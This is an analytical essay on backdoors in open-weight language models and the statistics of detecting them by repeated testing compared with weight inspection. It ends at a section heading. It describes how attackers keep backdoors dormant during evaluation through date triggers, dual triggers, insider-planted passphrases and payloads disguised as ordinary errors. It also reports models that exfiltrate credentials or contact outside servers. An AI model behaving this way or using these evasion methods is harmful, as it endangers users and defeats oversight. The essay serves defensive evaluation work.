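# Can repeated behavioural testing replace the search for backdoors in model weights?

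## Tendencies, triggers and two ways of checking a model

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its abilities lie in its weights, which a Microsoft post about a tool for scanning models describes as large tables of numbers. Ordinary code turns those numbers into output. A developer sets the weights by training the model on an enormous body of text. The developer, or anyone else who has the weights, can then adjust them by training the model further on a smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. Many developers let the public download their weights, and other people fine-tune these open-weight models for their own purposes. They upload the results to public repositories, from which strangers install them.

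Whoever installs such a model risks installing a backdoor that an earlier owner put into the weights. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. What the model does once triggered is called the payload. Two obvious ways to check for a backdoor are to give the model many tasks and judge the results, or to examine the weights. Some people who favour testing argue that it makes examining the weights unnecessary, because enough trials will reveal any bad behaviour.

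### One assistant in two versions

Suppose a company downloads a coding assistant. Many programming tasks call for a library, a package of ready-made code, and sometimes there is both a secure library and an insecure one to choose from. A model the company already trusts picks the insecure library in 20% of ordinary tasks.

Version A of the downloaded assistant picks the insecure library in 30% of ordinary tasks. Version B always picks it when a certain phrase appears in the prompt. On every other task, version B makes the same choices as the trusted model, including the bad ones.

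Version A has a tendency: a behaviour that occurs at a measurable rate on ordinary inputs, with no special trigger. Version B has a backdoor, with the phrase as trigger and the insecure library as payload. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write a backdoor down as a rule with two branches. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model produces output y when it receives input x. Then

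p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if the trigger is in x, and p_b(y | x) otherwise,

where p_b is the baseline behaviour and p_t the behaviour that the attacker wants. For version B, p_b is simply the trusted model. Version A has no branches.

A trigger can be a type of request or a date as well as a phrase. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes five open-weight models fine-tuned to behave normally until somebody asked them to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Once the system date reached a chosen year, the models in *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) sent the user's credentials to an outsider while doing the requested work.

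Motive doesn't separate the two versions, because A can also be planted deliberately. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, needed only ten poisoned examples and less than $100 to make an open-weight model reliably write code that lets attackers run commands on someone else's machine. The article calls the result a backdoor but mentions no trigger. If there was none, she had planted a tendency on purpose, and ordinary testing would have had a good chance of exposing it.

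Not every dependence on context is a backdoor. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton ran more than 2,800 trials on five coding models, and three of the four Chinese ones wrote code with more flaws when the prompt presented the user as working for the US government, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026). Booz Allen says its evidence does not show backdoors or deliberate insertion. This seems right, because the models also wrote flawed code for the neutral user, and changing the user changed the amount. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* also uses the word "triggers" for this kind of shift, though CrowdStrike measured a rate that varies with the prompt.

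Even a clean switch from one behaviour to another may be harmless. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, point out that a prompt beginning "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish. The mechanism is much like a backdoor's. Any useful model contains almost endlessly many such switches, so a detector that flagged them all would flag every model that follows instructions.

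### Why nobody can read weights like source code

A model file can carry ordinary malware, which ordinary malware scanners look for. A backdoor in the weights is different because no line of code contains it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) explain in *AI Integrity* that software developers write explicit instructions, whereas a model learns its behaviour from patterns in its training data. Version B contains billions of numbers. Multiplying them with an encoded prompt has the same effect as the rule "if the phrase appears, choose the insecure library", but that rule isn't written anywhere in the model.

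*You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from the code security company Semgrep, compares models with conventional software. An expert given only a compiled program can still take it apart and work out a full description of what it does. Nobody can do anything close to this for models.

flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* responds that reverse engineering is the wrong standard, and that buyers should want proof of a model's lineage and of the file's integrity. This has some merit, because a digital signature can establish that a file is the one its publisher released. But a signature cannot help when the publisher is the attacker, which is the case Pallakonda and colleagues study.

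Weights are sometimes partly readable. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger phrase from the weights of small fine-tuned models without running them. Part of a trigger is valuable to a defender, but it is far from a description of everything the model will do.

Attackers can alter a model's weights with little effort. They can upload a model they trained themselves, or plant poisoned documents on the web for someone else's model to learn from. They can also edit the weights directly, without training. Microsoft researchers implanted a backdoor by changing fewer than ten dormant neurons, units of the network that rarely activate, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

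### Two kinds of chance in a trial

A trial consists of giving the model one prompt and judging one output. The result depends on chance in two ways. The tester draws the prompt at random from the test distribution, which is the population of prompts that the test covers. The model then usually samples its text from a range of likely continuations, so it can answer the same prompt differently on a second attempt.

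To see how these fit together, let D(x) be the probability of drawing prompt x, and let q(x) be the probability that the model, given x, picks the insecure library. The rate that a test estimates is

R = Σ D(x) q(x),

with the sum running over all prompts. Repeating a single prompt a thousand times gives a good estimate of q(x) for that prompt and no information about q anywhere else. So if the company takes one task without the phrase and runs version B on it all week, it will learn very precisely that version B behaves like the trusted model on that task.

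Drawing fresh prompts is better, but only as far as the trigger turns up among them. Call the probability that a drawn prompt contains the trigger the trigger rate, t, and suppose that the phrase is no likelier in one sort of task than another. Then for version B

R = 0.20(1 − t) + 1.00t = 0.20 + 0.80t.

If one prompt in a thousand contains the phrase, R is 0.2008. In a thousand trials, the company should expect about 200 insecure choices from the trusted model and, on average, less than one more from version B. If no prompt contains the phrase, R is exactly 0.20, however long the test runs.

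The payload can also make a backdoor hard to detect. Even if the phrase turns up once and version B picks the insecure library, testers are unlikely to notice, because the output looks like the 200 other bad choices around it. A payload such as sending away the user's credentials is easier to detect, because a sound model never does this and a single instance is enough to show that the model is compromised. Banerjee and Aarne describe a scenario in which an attacker exploits this difficulty with a compromised coding model that adds subtle bugs at a rate within the normal range for machine-written code.

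Sampling many outputs from one prompt can sometimes help reveal a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues prompt a model with only the marker that opens a user's turn and generate 510 outputs under different sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond with fragments of the examples that taught them the backdoor, including the trigger, because they have memorised their training data. This method can expose leaked training data, but it does not measure how often the model produces the payload in ordinary use.

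### Who can run which check

A black-box test sends inputs to a model and examines only its outputs. White-box inspection can also examine the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing an input. Which method a person can use depends on how they got the model.

| Who | Has | Can carry out |
|---|---|---|
| API customer, who uses a model on the provider's servers | Inputs and outputs | Black-box tests, within the provider's limits |
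| Downloader | The weights as well | Black-box tests without such limits, and white-box inspection |
| Developer | The weights, training data, training recipe and earlier versions | All of the above, plus a search of the data and comparison with a cleanly trained twin |

Downloading a model helps with black-box testing as well as white-box work. An API provider can replace the model between trials without telling anyone, as flyingpenguin complains, whereas a downloaded file does not change. The downloader also controls the sampling settings. Pallakonda and colleagues found that they could expose their own backdoor by increasing the randomness of the outputs. This is effectively a black-box test, though they list it as available to anyone with the weights. Their audit of the weights also required a benign model trained with the same recipe as the suspect model, which is realistic for a large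 model repository but not for most users.

People who download a model rarely receive its training data. *Watch the Weights* (2025) points out that this limits white-box inspection, because most methods that read activations must run the model on a set of inputs and can detect only behaviour that those inputs bring out. An inspector who never gives version B the phrase may therefore be in much the same position as a tester who never does.

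### Is behaviour all that matters?

What we can call the behavioural view starts from the fact that a model's weights do no harm until they produce output. If a company is worried about insecure code, it can count how often the model writes it. This requires no theory of how the model works inside, and it works the same way whether the insecure code results from an accident or an attack. It is clearly the right way to catch version A. Banerjee and Aarne regard systematic political bias as the least concerning form of subversion because standard evaluations detect it fairly easily, and Microsoft calls testing for known behaviours relatively straightforward. By contrast, an odd pattern in the weights gives a company little to act on until someone can connect it with something the model does.

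Defenders of the behavioural view can also argue that the worry about hidden backdoors is largely speculative. US officials fear such backdoors in Chinese models, but nobody has established this with solid evidence, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models. That may be slightly too strong, since Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher who placed text in public code repositories and so gave the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 a way around its own safety rules. But that researcher was an outsider, and no one has shown a publisher releasing anything like version B.

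On the adversarial view, only behaviour matters, but ordinary behaviour is not a fair sample of how a model can behave. Hughes and colleagues argue that the only backdoors worth defending against are those that regular audits miss, since no one would deploy a model that failed an audit. A clean test record is therefore what the maker of version B set out to produce.

The behavioural view depends on t, in the formula for R, being about the same in the test as in the deployment distribution, the population of prompts that the model meets in use. But the attacker can influence t in both. Banerjee and Aarne describe two ways to exploit this. Insiders at the target companies can slip a passphrase into the files the coding model will work on. Alternatively, the backdoor can require two triggers at once, signs of an American codebase and something like a particular company's name, so that it stays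 dormant in the developer's own tests. Then t is zero for the tester but can be close to one for the victim. If the trigger is a date, t changes from 0 in every trial before that date to 1 in every use after it, without any further action by the attacker.

Repeated testing therefore seems unable to replace the search for backdoors when the publisher is under suspicion, but that doesn't mean the search will succeed. Hughes and colleagues claim that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective, partly because such a backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger is present. That is true almost by definition of the model's outputs, but the claim needs evidence if it is meant to cover the weights too. Bullwinkel and colleagues report recovering working triggers with no prior knowledge of the trigger or payload. Even the models that Hughes and colleagues backdoored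 showed a visible side effect, because they were much easier to persuade to break their safety rules, though the team stresses that these backdoors were crude.

### Finding, estimating, ruling out

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three aims: finding a fault, estimating how often it occurs, and ruling it out.

A tester looking for a fault can use any method, including guessing and provoking the model, because one genuine instance is enough. Estimating how often the fault occurs requires prompts drawn as they occur in use. A dispute in October 2026 was about this difference. The Indian Express reported in *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* that the Canadian company Cohere had found that a model from Alibaba's Qwen family had tried to send a test string to a server in Beijing. Cohere then gave the model the beginning of a network command and let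 it fill in the address, and some of the addresses belonged to Alibaba. Critics objected that this steered the model towards the behaviour and did not measure how often it occurs unprompted. They were right about the rate, but the first attempt happened without such steering, and it is still a genuine instance even if the rate is low.

Finding the fault in version A is nearly the same task as estimating how often it makes insecure choices. The trusted model also makes an insecure choice in one of every five tasks, so a single one is not evidence of a fault. In version B, the fault is the link between the phrase and the library, and a tester who has found the phrase can confirm the link in a handful of trials.

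Ruling out a backdoor is far harder, because it is a claim about every prompt, including those nobody tried. It is easy if the company holds the trusted original and every weight in the download is identical, because then nobody has tampered with the model since. But a fine-tuned model differs from its original by design, so somebody has to judge whether the differences are harmless. Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". Tanveer (2026) tested a scanner on 22 models in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*. It labelled four of the five backdoored models as backdoored and the fifth as "suspicious", the same label it gave all 17 clean models.

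## What repeated trials can establish

Behavioural testing doesn't require trying every prompt, which nobody could do. A company can test a few hundred randomly chosen prompts and draw conclusions about the enormous population they came from, with a known chance of being wrong, as pollsters do with voters. This works very well for version A, the assistant that picks the insecure library in 30% of ordinary tasks, compared with 20% for the trusted model.

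### Telling 30% from 20%

Suppose the company draws n tasks at random for version A and another n for the trusted model. It scores each output 1 if the model picked the insecure library and 0 if it didn't. The trusted model's rate is the baseline. Without a baseline, the company could measure version A's 30% rate precisely and still not know whether 30% is normal for tasks of this kind.

A score that equals 1 with probability p, and 0 otherwise, has variance p(1 − p). This comes to 0.16 for the trusted model and 0.21 for version A. Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, and when we subtract one average from another, their variances add. The standard error measures how far the difference between the two measured rates typically strays from the true difference. Here it is

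SE = √((0.16 + 0.21) / n).

The company now has to decide how often it is willing to be wrong. If it wants only a 5% chance of a false alarm when the models are really alike, it should ignore any difference smaller than 1.96 standard errors. It also wants a good chance of noticing a real difference. This chance is the test's power, and 80% is a common target. To reach 80%, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the cut-off. So the true difference of 0.10 must equal 2.80 standard errors, and solving for n gives

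n = 2.80² × 0.37 / 0.10² ≈ 290.

About 290 independent tasks per model are enough. A typical result would be 87 insecure choices from version A and 58 from the trusted model. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 3 to 17 percentage points. (A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments.) Since the interval excludes zero, the company can conclude that version A is worse, but it has only a rough estimate of how much worse.

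The formula does not depend on the number of possible prompts or the number of weights in the model. The company can run the test without the publisher's cooperation, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test with fresh tasks. This makes a very strong case for statistical testing, and the rest of this section does not weaken it for behaviours like version A's.

Smaller differences take more tasks to detect, because n grows with the inverse square of the difference. If version A picked the insecure library in 25% of tasks, the company would need about 1,090 tasks per model, and at 21% it would need about 25,500. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a general version of the formula for language models. In his worked example, detecting a three-point difference between two models takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000.

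The company can use fewer tasks if it gives both models the same ones and compares the results task by task. Some tasks lead every model to choose the insecure library and others lead none to, and much of this variation cancels in the comparison. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, about 150 shared tasks give the same precision as 290 separate tasks for each model.

If the choice of library depends only on the next piece of text, a company that has downloaded the weights can read the model's probability for each option instead of sampling outputs. In one of Miller's examples, this removes two thirds of the variance. The method doesn't work for a model that reasons at length before it chooses.

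### How the count goes wrong

The figure of 290 assumes independent tasks. Suppose the company collects 290 outputs by running each of 29 tasks ten times. If the task largely determines which library the model picks, the ten outputs for a task will nearly all use the same one, and the company will have little more than 29 independent observations. The same is true of ten paraphrases of one task.

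The remedy is to compute clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within each group of related questions. Miller did this for DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. The clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 when the questions were treated as independent. DROP's 9,622 questions therefore carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

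Repetition still has some value because it averages out the randomness in the model's sampling. Miller works through a case in which the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No amount of repetition cuts it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

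How much repetition helps depends on the task. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two sets of puzzles on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent when given the same question again, and performance varied more between questions. On questions about logical validity, performance varied more between repeats of the same question than between questions. An evaluator who can run only a limited number of trials should use them on new questions in the first case, while repeats are more useful in the second.

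Miller advises against removing the sampling noise by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its outputs, to zero. Suppose, for example, that version A picks the insecure library with probability 0.3 on every task. At temperature zero a model always picks its most likely option, so version A would pick the secure library every time and pass with a perfect score.

A tester who varies the prompt in many ways, as CrowdStrike did with political topics, has many chances to find a difference that isn't there. With 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons. For version A, the resulting threshold of 0.25% requires only about twice as many tasks, roughly 550 instead of 290. The correction works only if the tester counts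 every comparison, including those that found nothing and were left out of the write-up.

Then somebody, or more often another language model, has to judge the outputs. Suppose the judge flags 90% of insecure choices and wrongly flags 5% of secure ones. If the true rate is p, the measured rate is

0.90p + 0.05(1 − p).

The trusted model's 20% becomes 22%, and version A's 30% becomes 30.5%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.5, so the company needs about 420 tasks per model. This is tolerable, and the company can correct for it by having people check a sample of the judge's verdicts. It is worse if the judge errs more often on one model than the other, perhaps because it is used to the trusted model's style. The test can then show a difference between two equally secure models, and a larger sample only makes the company more confident in that false result.

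Even a good judge can produce far more false alarms than real detections when the behaviour is rare. If a model produces the payload once in 10,000 outputs and the judge wrongly flags 1% of clean outputs, the tester has to check about 100 false alarms for each real case.

### Error bars in practice

*evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, criticises the field for mostly treating scores as exact measurements and publishing them without error bars. Yet two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models. Messing found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). The method in that paper sensibly includes a comparison of two samples from the same model, where any difference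 detected must be a false alarm.

NIST invited comments until the end of March 2026 on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against applying results beyond their intended scope. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues at NIST (2026), separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has a wider confidence interval because the choice of questions adds uncertainty, so two models can differ significantly on the first and not on the second.

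The company choosing a coding assistant cares about the second figure, since it will never again set exactly those 290 tasks. But "similar questions" means questions like the ones in the test. If the company's real work differs from the test in a way that matters, neither figure describes the assistant's performance on that work. The best-practice document of NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes adversarial probing for vulnerabilities from its scope. This is a reasonable division of labour, but an evaluator could follow all of the guidance and never look for version B.

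### Waiting for the trigger

For version B, everything depends on t, the share of test prompts that contain its trigger phrase. One prompt lacks the phrase with probability 1 − t. If the m prompts are independent, all of them lack it with probability (1 − t)^m. So the chance of seeing at least one triggered output is

1 − (1 − t)^m.

For a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once, the tester needs (1 − t)^m = 0.05, where t is the chance that a random prompt contains the trigger and m is the number of prompts. Because ln(1 − t) ≈ −t when t is small, taking logarithms gives m ≈ 3/t. A one-in-a-million trigger therefore takes about 3 million random prompts. With one million, the tester still has a 37% chance of never meeting it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives the same requirement in general form, showing that the tester needs at least ln(1/η)/t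 trials to keep the chance of missing the trigger below η.

A trial that contains the trigger helps only if the tester notices the payload, and version B's payload looks like the trusted model's ordinary bad choices. A tester who looks only at the overall rate of bad choices has to detect a rise from 0.20 to 0.20 + 0.80t. By the sample size formula, the number of trials needed soon becomes impractically large as t falls.

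| Trigger rate in the test | Prompts for a 95% chance of meeting the trigger | Tasks per model for an 80% chance of noticing the higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 40,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3.9 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 3.9 trillion |
| 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Making the trigger ten times rarer multiplies the middle column by ten and the last column by a hundred. A company with both sets of weights could avoid the many trials in the last column by comparing the probabilities that the two models give to each library, task by task. If version B matched the trusted model exactly on every prompt without the trigger phrase, the difference would be obvious on the first prompt with it. But fine-tuned models rarely match that exactly.

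The bottom row of the table shows the serious difficulty. If t is zero, as it is for a date trigger before its date, then 1 − (1 − t)^m is zero for every m.

Testers choose the test distribution, so they can set the clock forward or write prompts about the Linux kernel. If a lucky guess brings the trigger into one prompt in ten, about 30 prompts give a 95% chance of hitting it. This is a good reason to spend money on varying the prompts before adding more of them. But variety helps only with triggers that somebody thinks of. An attacker can use a random string of eight lowercase letters and digits. There are 2.8 trillion such strings, so even a tester who has guessed the format is unlikely to find the right one.

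Srivastava points out that a trigger can be rare in testing but common in use, even without an attacker. A self-driving car might encounter snow in very few of its tests but on nearly every trip if its owner lives in a snowy region. He uses this gap to prove lower bounds on the error of any estimate of risk in use.

### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose the company worries about stolen credentials, runs 3,000 independent trials, and sees no theft. What may it conclude?

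If the true rate of theft per trial is p, then n trials all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The company can ask how large p could be before a clean record became surprising. Taking "surprising" to mean a probability below 5%, it sets (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, no failures in n trials gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. The bound comes from the same equation as the one for meeting a trigger, solved for the rate instead of the number of trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations without a complication. At n = 30, the rule gives 10%, which is already close to the exact bound of 9.5%.

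Zero thefts in 3,000 trials are consistent with a theft rate as high as 0.1%. At that rate, 10 million requests from the company's staff would lead to 10,000 thefts. The true number may well be zero, but the test alone can't show that.

Treating the upper bound as an estimate leads to mistakes in the other direction. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule is pessimistic, and that mixing it with other methods can make comparisons between options incoherent. Suppose long experience puts some fault in the trusted model at 0.5%, and the new model shows none in 300 trials. The rule gives an upper bound of 1%. It would be wrong to conclude that the new model is twice as bad, since the data are compatible with its being better.

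The bound also depends on the share of real failures that the judge catches. If that share is s, n trials with no detected failures give an upper bound of 3/(sn) on the failure rate. When s is 90%, the bound is only about 11% higher than with a perfect judge. But a payload written to look like a harmless slip could push s towards zero, and a clean record would then give no useful bound.

Most importantly, the bound holds only for the distribution that the company sampled. Suppose the trigger appears in one of every 10,000 test prompts, but in one of every ten prompts that the company's staff write, because an insider has put the phrase into their files. The test has a 74% chance of coming out clean. If it does, the resulting bound of 0.1% is correct for the test distribution, where the true rate is 0.01%. But the rate in use is 10%, so the 10 million requests lead to a million thefts.

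### An older argument about aircraft and reactors

Engineers faced a similar problem in the early 1990s, when software was taking over safety-critical jobs in aircraft and power stations. A common requirement was a failure probability of around one in a billion per hour or per flight, and somebody had to show that the software met it.

In 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing could not do this. They began with the formula above, using p for the chance that a program fails on one input. If a system is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

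They also considered two shortcuts. The first was to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement, but in one program the last bug that needed fixing would have taken about 340,000 years to appear. The second was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote on the output. If the versions fail independently, three mediocre ones make an excellent system. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. A company that polls several language models for protection should expect correlated failures too, especially if the models were derived from one original that already contained the backdoor.

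Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. They asked what an observer should believe after seeing a program run for a time t₀ without failure. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the probability that the program survives a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. By the same reasoning, after 3,000 clean trials there is an even chance that the next 3,000 will all be clean, but only a 0.03% chance that the next 10 million will be.

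That last figure assumes an observer with no prior knowledge, whereas most people would start with some, since most downloaded models are presumably not backdoored. Littlewood and Strigini allow for prior beliefs in their calculation, but they ask where the beliefs come from. In their example, an observer who wants to end up expecting a million hours without failure, and will only test for a thousand, must essentially have believed in the million hours at the start. A maker's good record provides only limited support for such a belief. If all n of its previous products succeeded, an observer with no other information should give the next one a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90% after eight successes. Even this assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and an attacker with a good reputation would want buyers to assume that.

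The enormous test times mostly do not carry over to language models. Aircraft software has to run at its own pace, whereas a company can run many copies of a model at once. If 100 copies each complete one trial a second, 3 million trials take a little over eight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but add that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the procedure that judges the program's outputs is trustworthy. They also say they never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, although later writers supposed they had. The limit depends on the system, the claim and the confidence that the buyer demands. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can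 quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

The old argument is also too favourable to testing, because it was made about accidental faults. Some accidental faults are extremely rare. In data from several large systems, about a third of faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. But an accidental fault that rarely appears in a representative test also rarely appears in use. Littlewood and Strigini therefore insisted that test inputs be statistically representative of operation, but an attacker can make sure that they are not.

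Neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini had a way to show by testing that a failure probability was as low as one in a billion. Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing options: relax the requirement, or give up on establishing it by experiment. Engineers who take the second option have to choose between methods such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) on grounds other than test results. Littlewood and Strigini recommended simple designs, small changes to trusted ones, and keeping safety-critical parts separate. Above all, they suggested designing the wider system so that nobody has to rely on near-perfect software. Under guidelines for the British nuclear industry, engineers were never to assume a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 for safety-critical software, and were to add separate safety mechanisms. The equivalent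 for a coding assistant would be to keep credentials out of its reach and have someone review the code it writes.

In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini also pointed out that one can ask how probable it is that a program has no fault at all, as well as how often it fails. Evidence from building and checking a program bears more directly on whether it has a fault than on how often it fails. Searching a model's weights likewise aims to establish how probable it is that the model has no backdoor, and clean trials add little evidence about this when the trigger is rare. Suppose a company thinks there is a 1% chance that a downloaded model contains a backdoor with a one-in-a-million trigger. After 3,000 clean trials, it should think the chance is 0.997%.

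## Measurements of insecure code in released models

Several teams have run repeated trials on released models with no known backdoors to see whether the code gets worse when the prompt mentions particular people or places. These trials look for tendencies, so the sample sizes and error bars from the last section apply directly.

### DeepSeek-R1 and Tibet

In November 2025, the US security company CrowdStrike published a study of DeepSeek-R1, whose weights the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January. CrowdStrike tested the open weights directly because DeepSeek's app and online service might add their own filters.

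CrowdStrike compiled 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, such as database access and cryptography. It varied only the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's request. The plain version described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added who the code was for ("for a financial institution"), where the customer was ("based in Tibet"), or both. Each model produced five outputs for every combination of task and system prompt. With 121 versions of the system prompt, including the plain one, that made 50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 outputs per model.

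A second language model judged the outputs on a scale from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the judge, a person at CrowdStrike scored 85 randomly chosen outputs in the same way. The judge's accuracy at identifying vulnerable code was 91%.

With the plain prompt, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. CrowdStrike also reports that mentions of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned there, led to significantly less secure code. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs showed much the same pattern, often more strongly.

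In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked the model for a complete website for a Uyghur community. The model built a working site with a sign-up form and an admin panel, but in the version CrowdStrike describes, anyone could open the admin panel without logging in. Across repeated requests, every site had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords with weak protection or none. Websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws. CrowdStrike doesn't say how many times it repeated the request, so this result is better read as an illustration than as a measurement.

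CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it negative associations with words like "Uyghurs". These associations could then have affected the code it writes. CrowdStrike suggests that this may be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model in one narrow behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated tasks.

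The first half of this story has some support. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the task in detail in its reasoning. No outside filter was running, so the refusals must have come from the weights. As for the second half, Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that in CrowdStrike's tests, code for an Islamic State computer system had nearly twice as many flaws as usual. This fits a general association with bad things better than a plot against China's opponents, since Islamic State has little support anywhere. But CrowdStrike's own post gives no figure for Islamic State, though it includes the group in its list of phrases.

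### How strong is the evidence?

CrowdStrike says several phrases produced statistically significant deviations from the baseline. It does not name a statistical test, publish error bars, or say whether it corrected for the number of phrases tested. It publishes the full list of phrases, with most company names removed, but not the rate of vulnerable code for each. It also leaves out the judge's instructions and the score at which an output counted as vulnerable.

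The calculations that follow are therefore not CrowdStrike's. They assume that each of the two published rates comes from a single configuration, and so from 50 × 5 = 250 outputs. This fits the figures, since 27.2% of 250 is exactly 68. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives

z = 0.082 / √((0.19 × 0.81 + 0.272 × 0.728) / 250) ≈ 2.2.

Taken alone, the Tibet result, a difference of 2.2 standard errors, passes the usual cut-off of 1.96. But CrowdStrike had 120 configurations to compare with the plain prompt. Even if none of the added phrases had an effect, we would expect three or four of the 120 to differ from the baseline by at least this much, in one direction or the other. Correcting for 120 comparisons raises the cut-off to about 3.5, well above the Tibet result.

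This calculation slightly understates CrowdStrike's evidence, because every configuration used the same 50 tasks and the results can be compared task by task. If variation between tasks accounts for half of the total variance, z rises to about 3.1 for these particular tasks, which is still below the threshold of 3.5, though that threshold reflects a strict correction.

A more serious problem is that the Tibet prompt adds both Tibet and an industrial control system to the plain prompt. The model may write worse code for industrial systems wherever they are. Comparing the Tibet prompt with prompts for an industrial control system in the USA, or in no stated place, would test this. CrowdStrike's list of phrases includes both, so the company presumably has the numbers, but it hasn't published them.

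The same data could support a much stronger test. CrowdStrike's list appears to combine 12 general contexts with nine options for place or group, and to add 13 named organisations on their own, since 12 × 9 + 13 = 121. If so, "based in Tibet" occurs in 12 configurations, which give 3,000 outputs, and the same contexts with no place or group give another 3,000. If these two pools also differed by 8.2 points, z would be about 7.6. With half that difference, it would be about 3.9. The corrected cut-off would fall to about 2.7, because there would be only eight places and groups to compare. Pooling also accounts for the industrial control system, which appears equally often in both pools. However, there would still be only 50 tasks, and if a handful of them produced the whole effect, we would know little about other tasks.

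The judge's error rate of 9% is about as large as the difference that CrowdStrike reports. This matters little if the judge errs equally often with and without the word "Tibet", but 85 human scores, fewer than one per configuration, are too few to check that. CrowdStrike also doesn't say whether the judge could see the system prompt. If it could, it might have scored code for Falun Gong more harshly.

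CrowdStrike may well be right, partly because the smaller model gave similar results on fresh outputs with their own sampling noise. But the one comparison with published numbers would not be convincing without the other evidence, which is mostly unpublished.

### An attempt to reproduce the result

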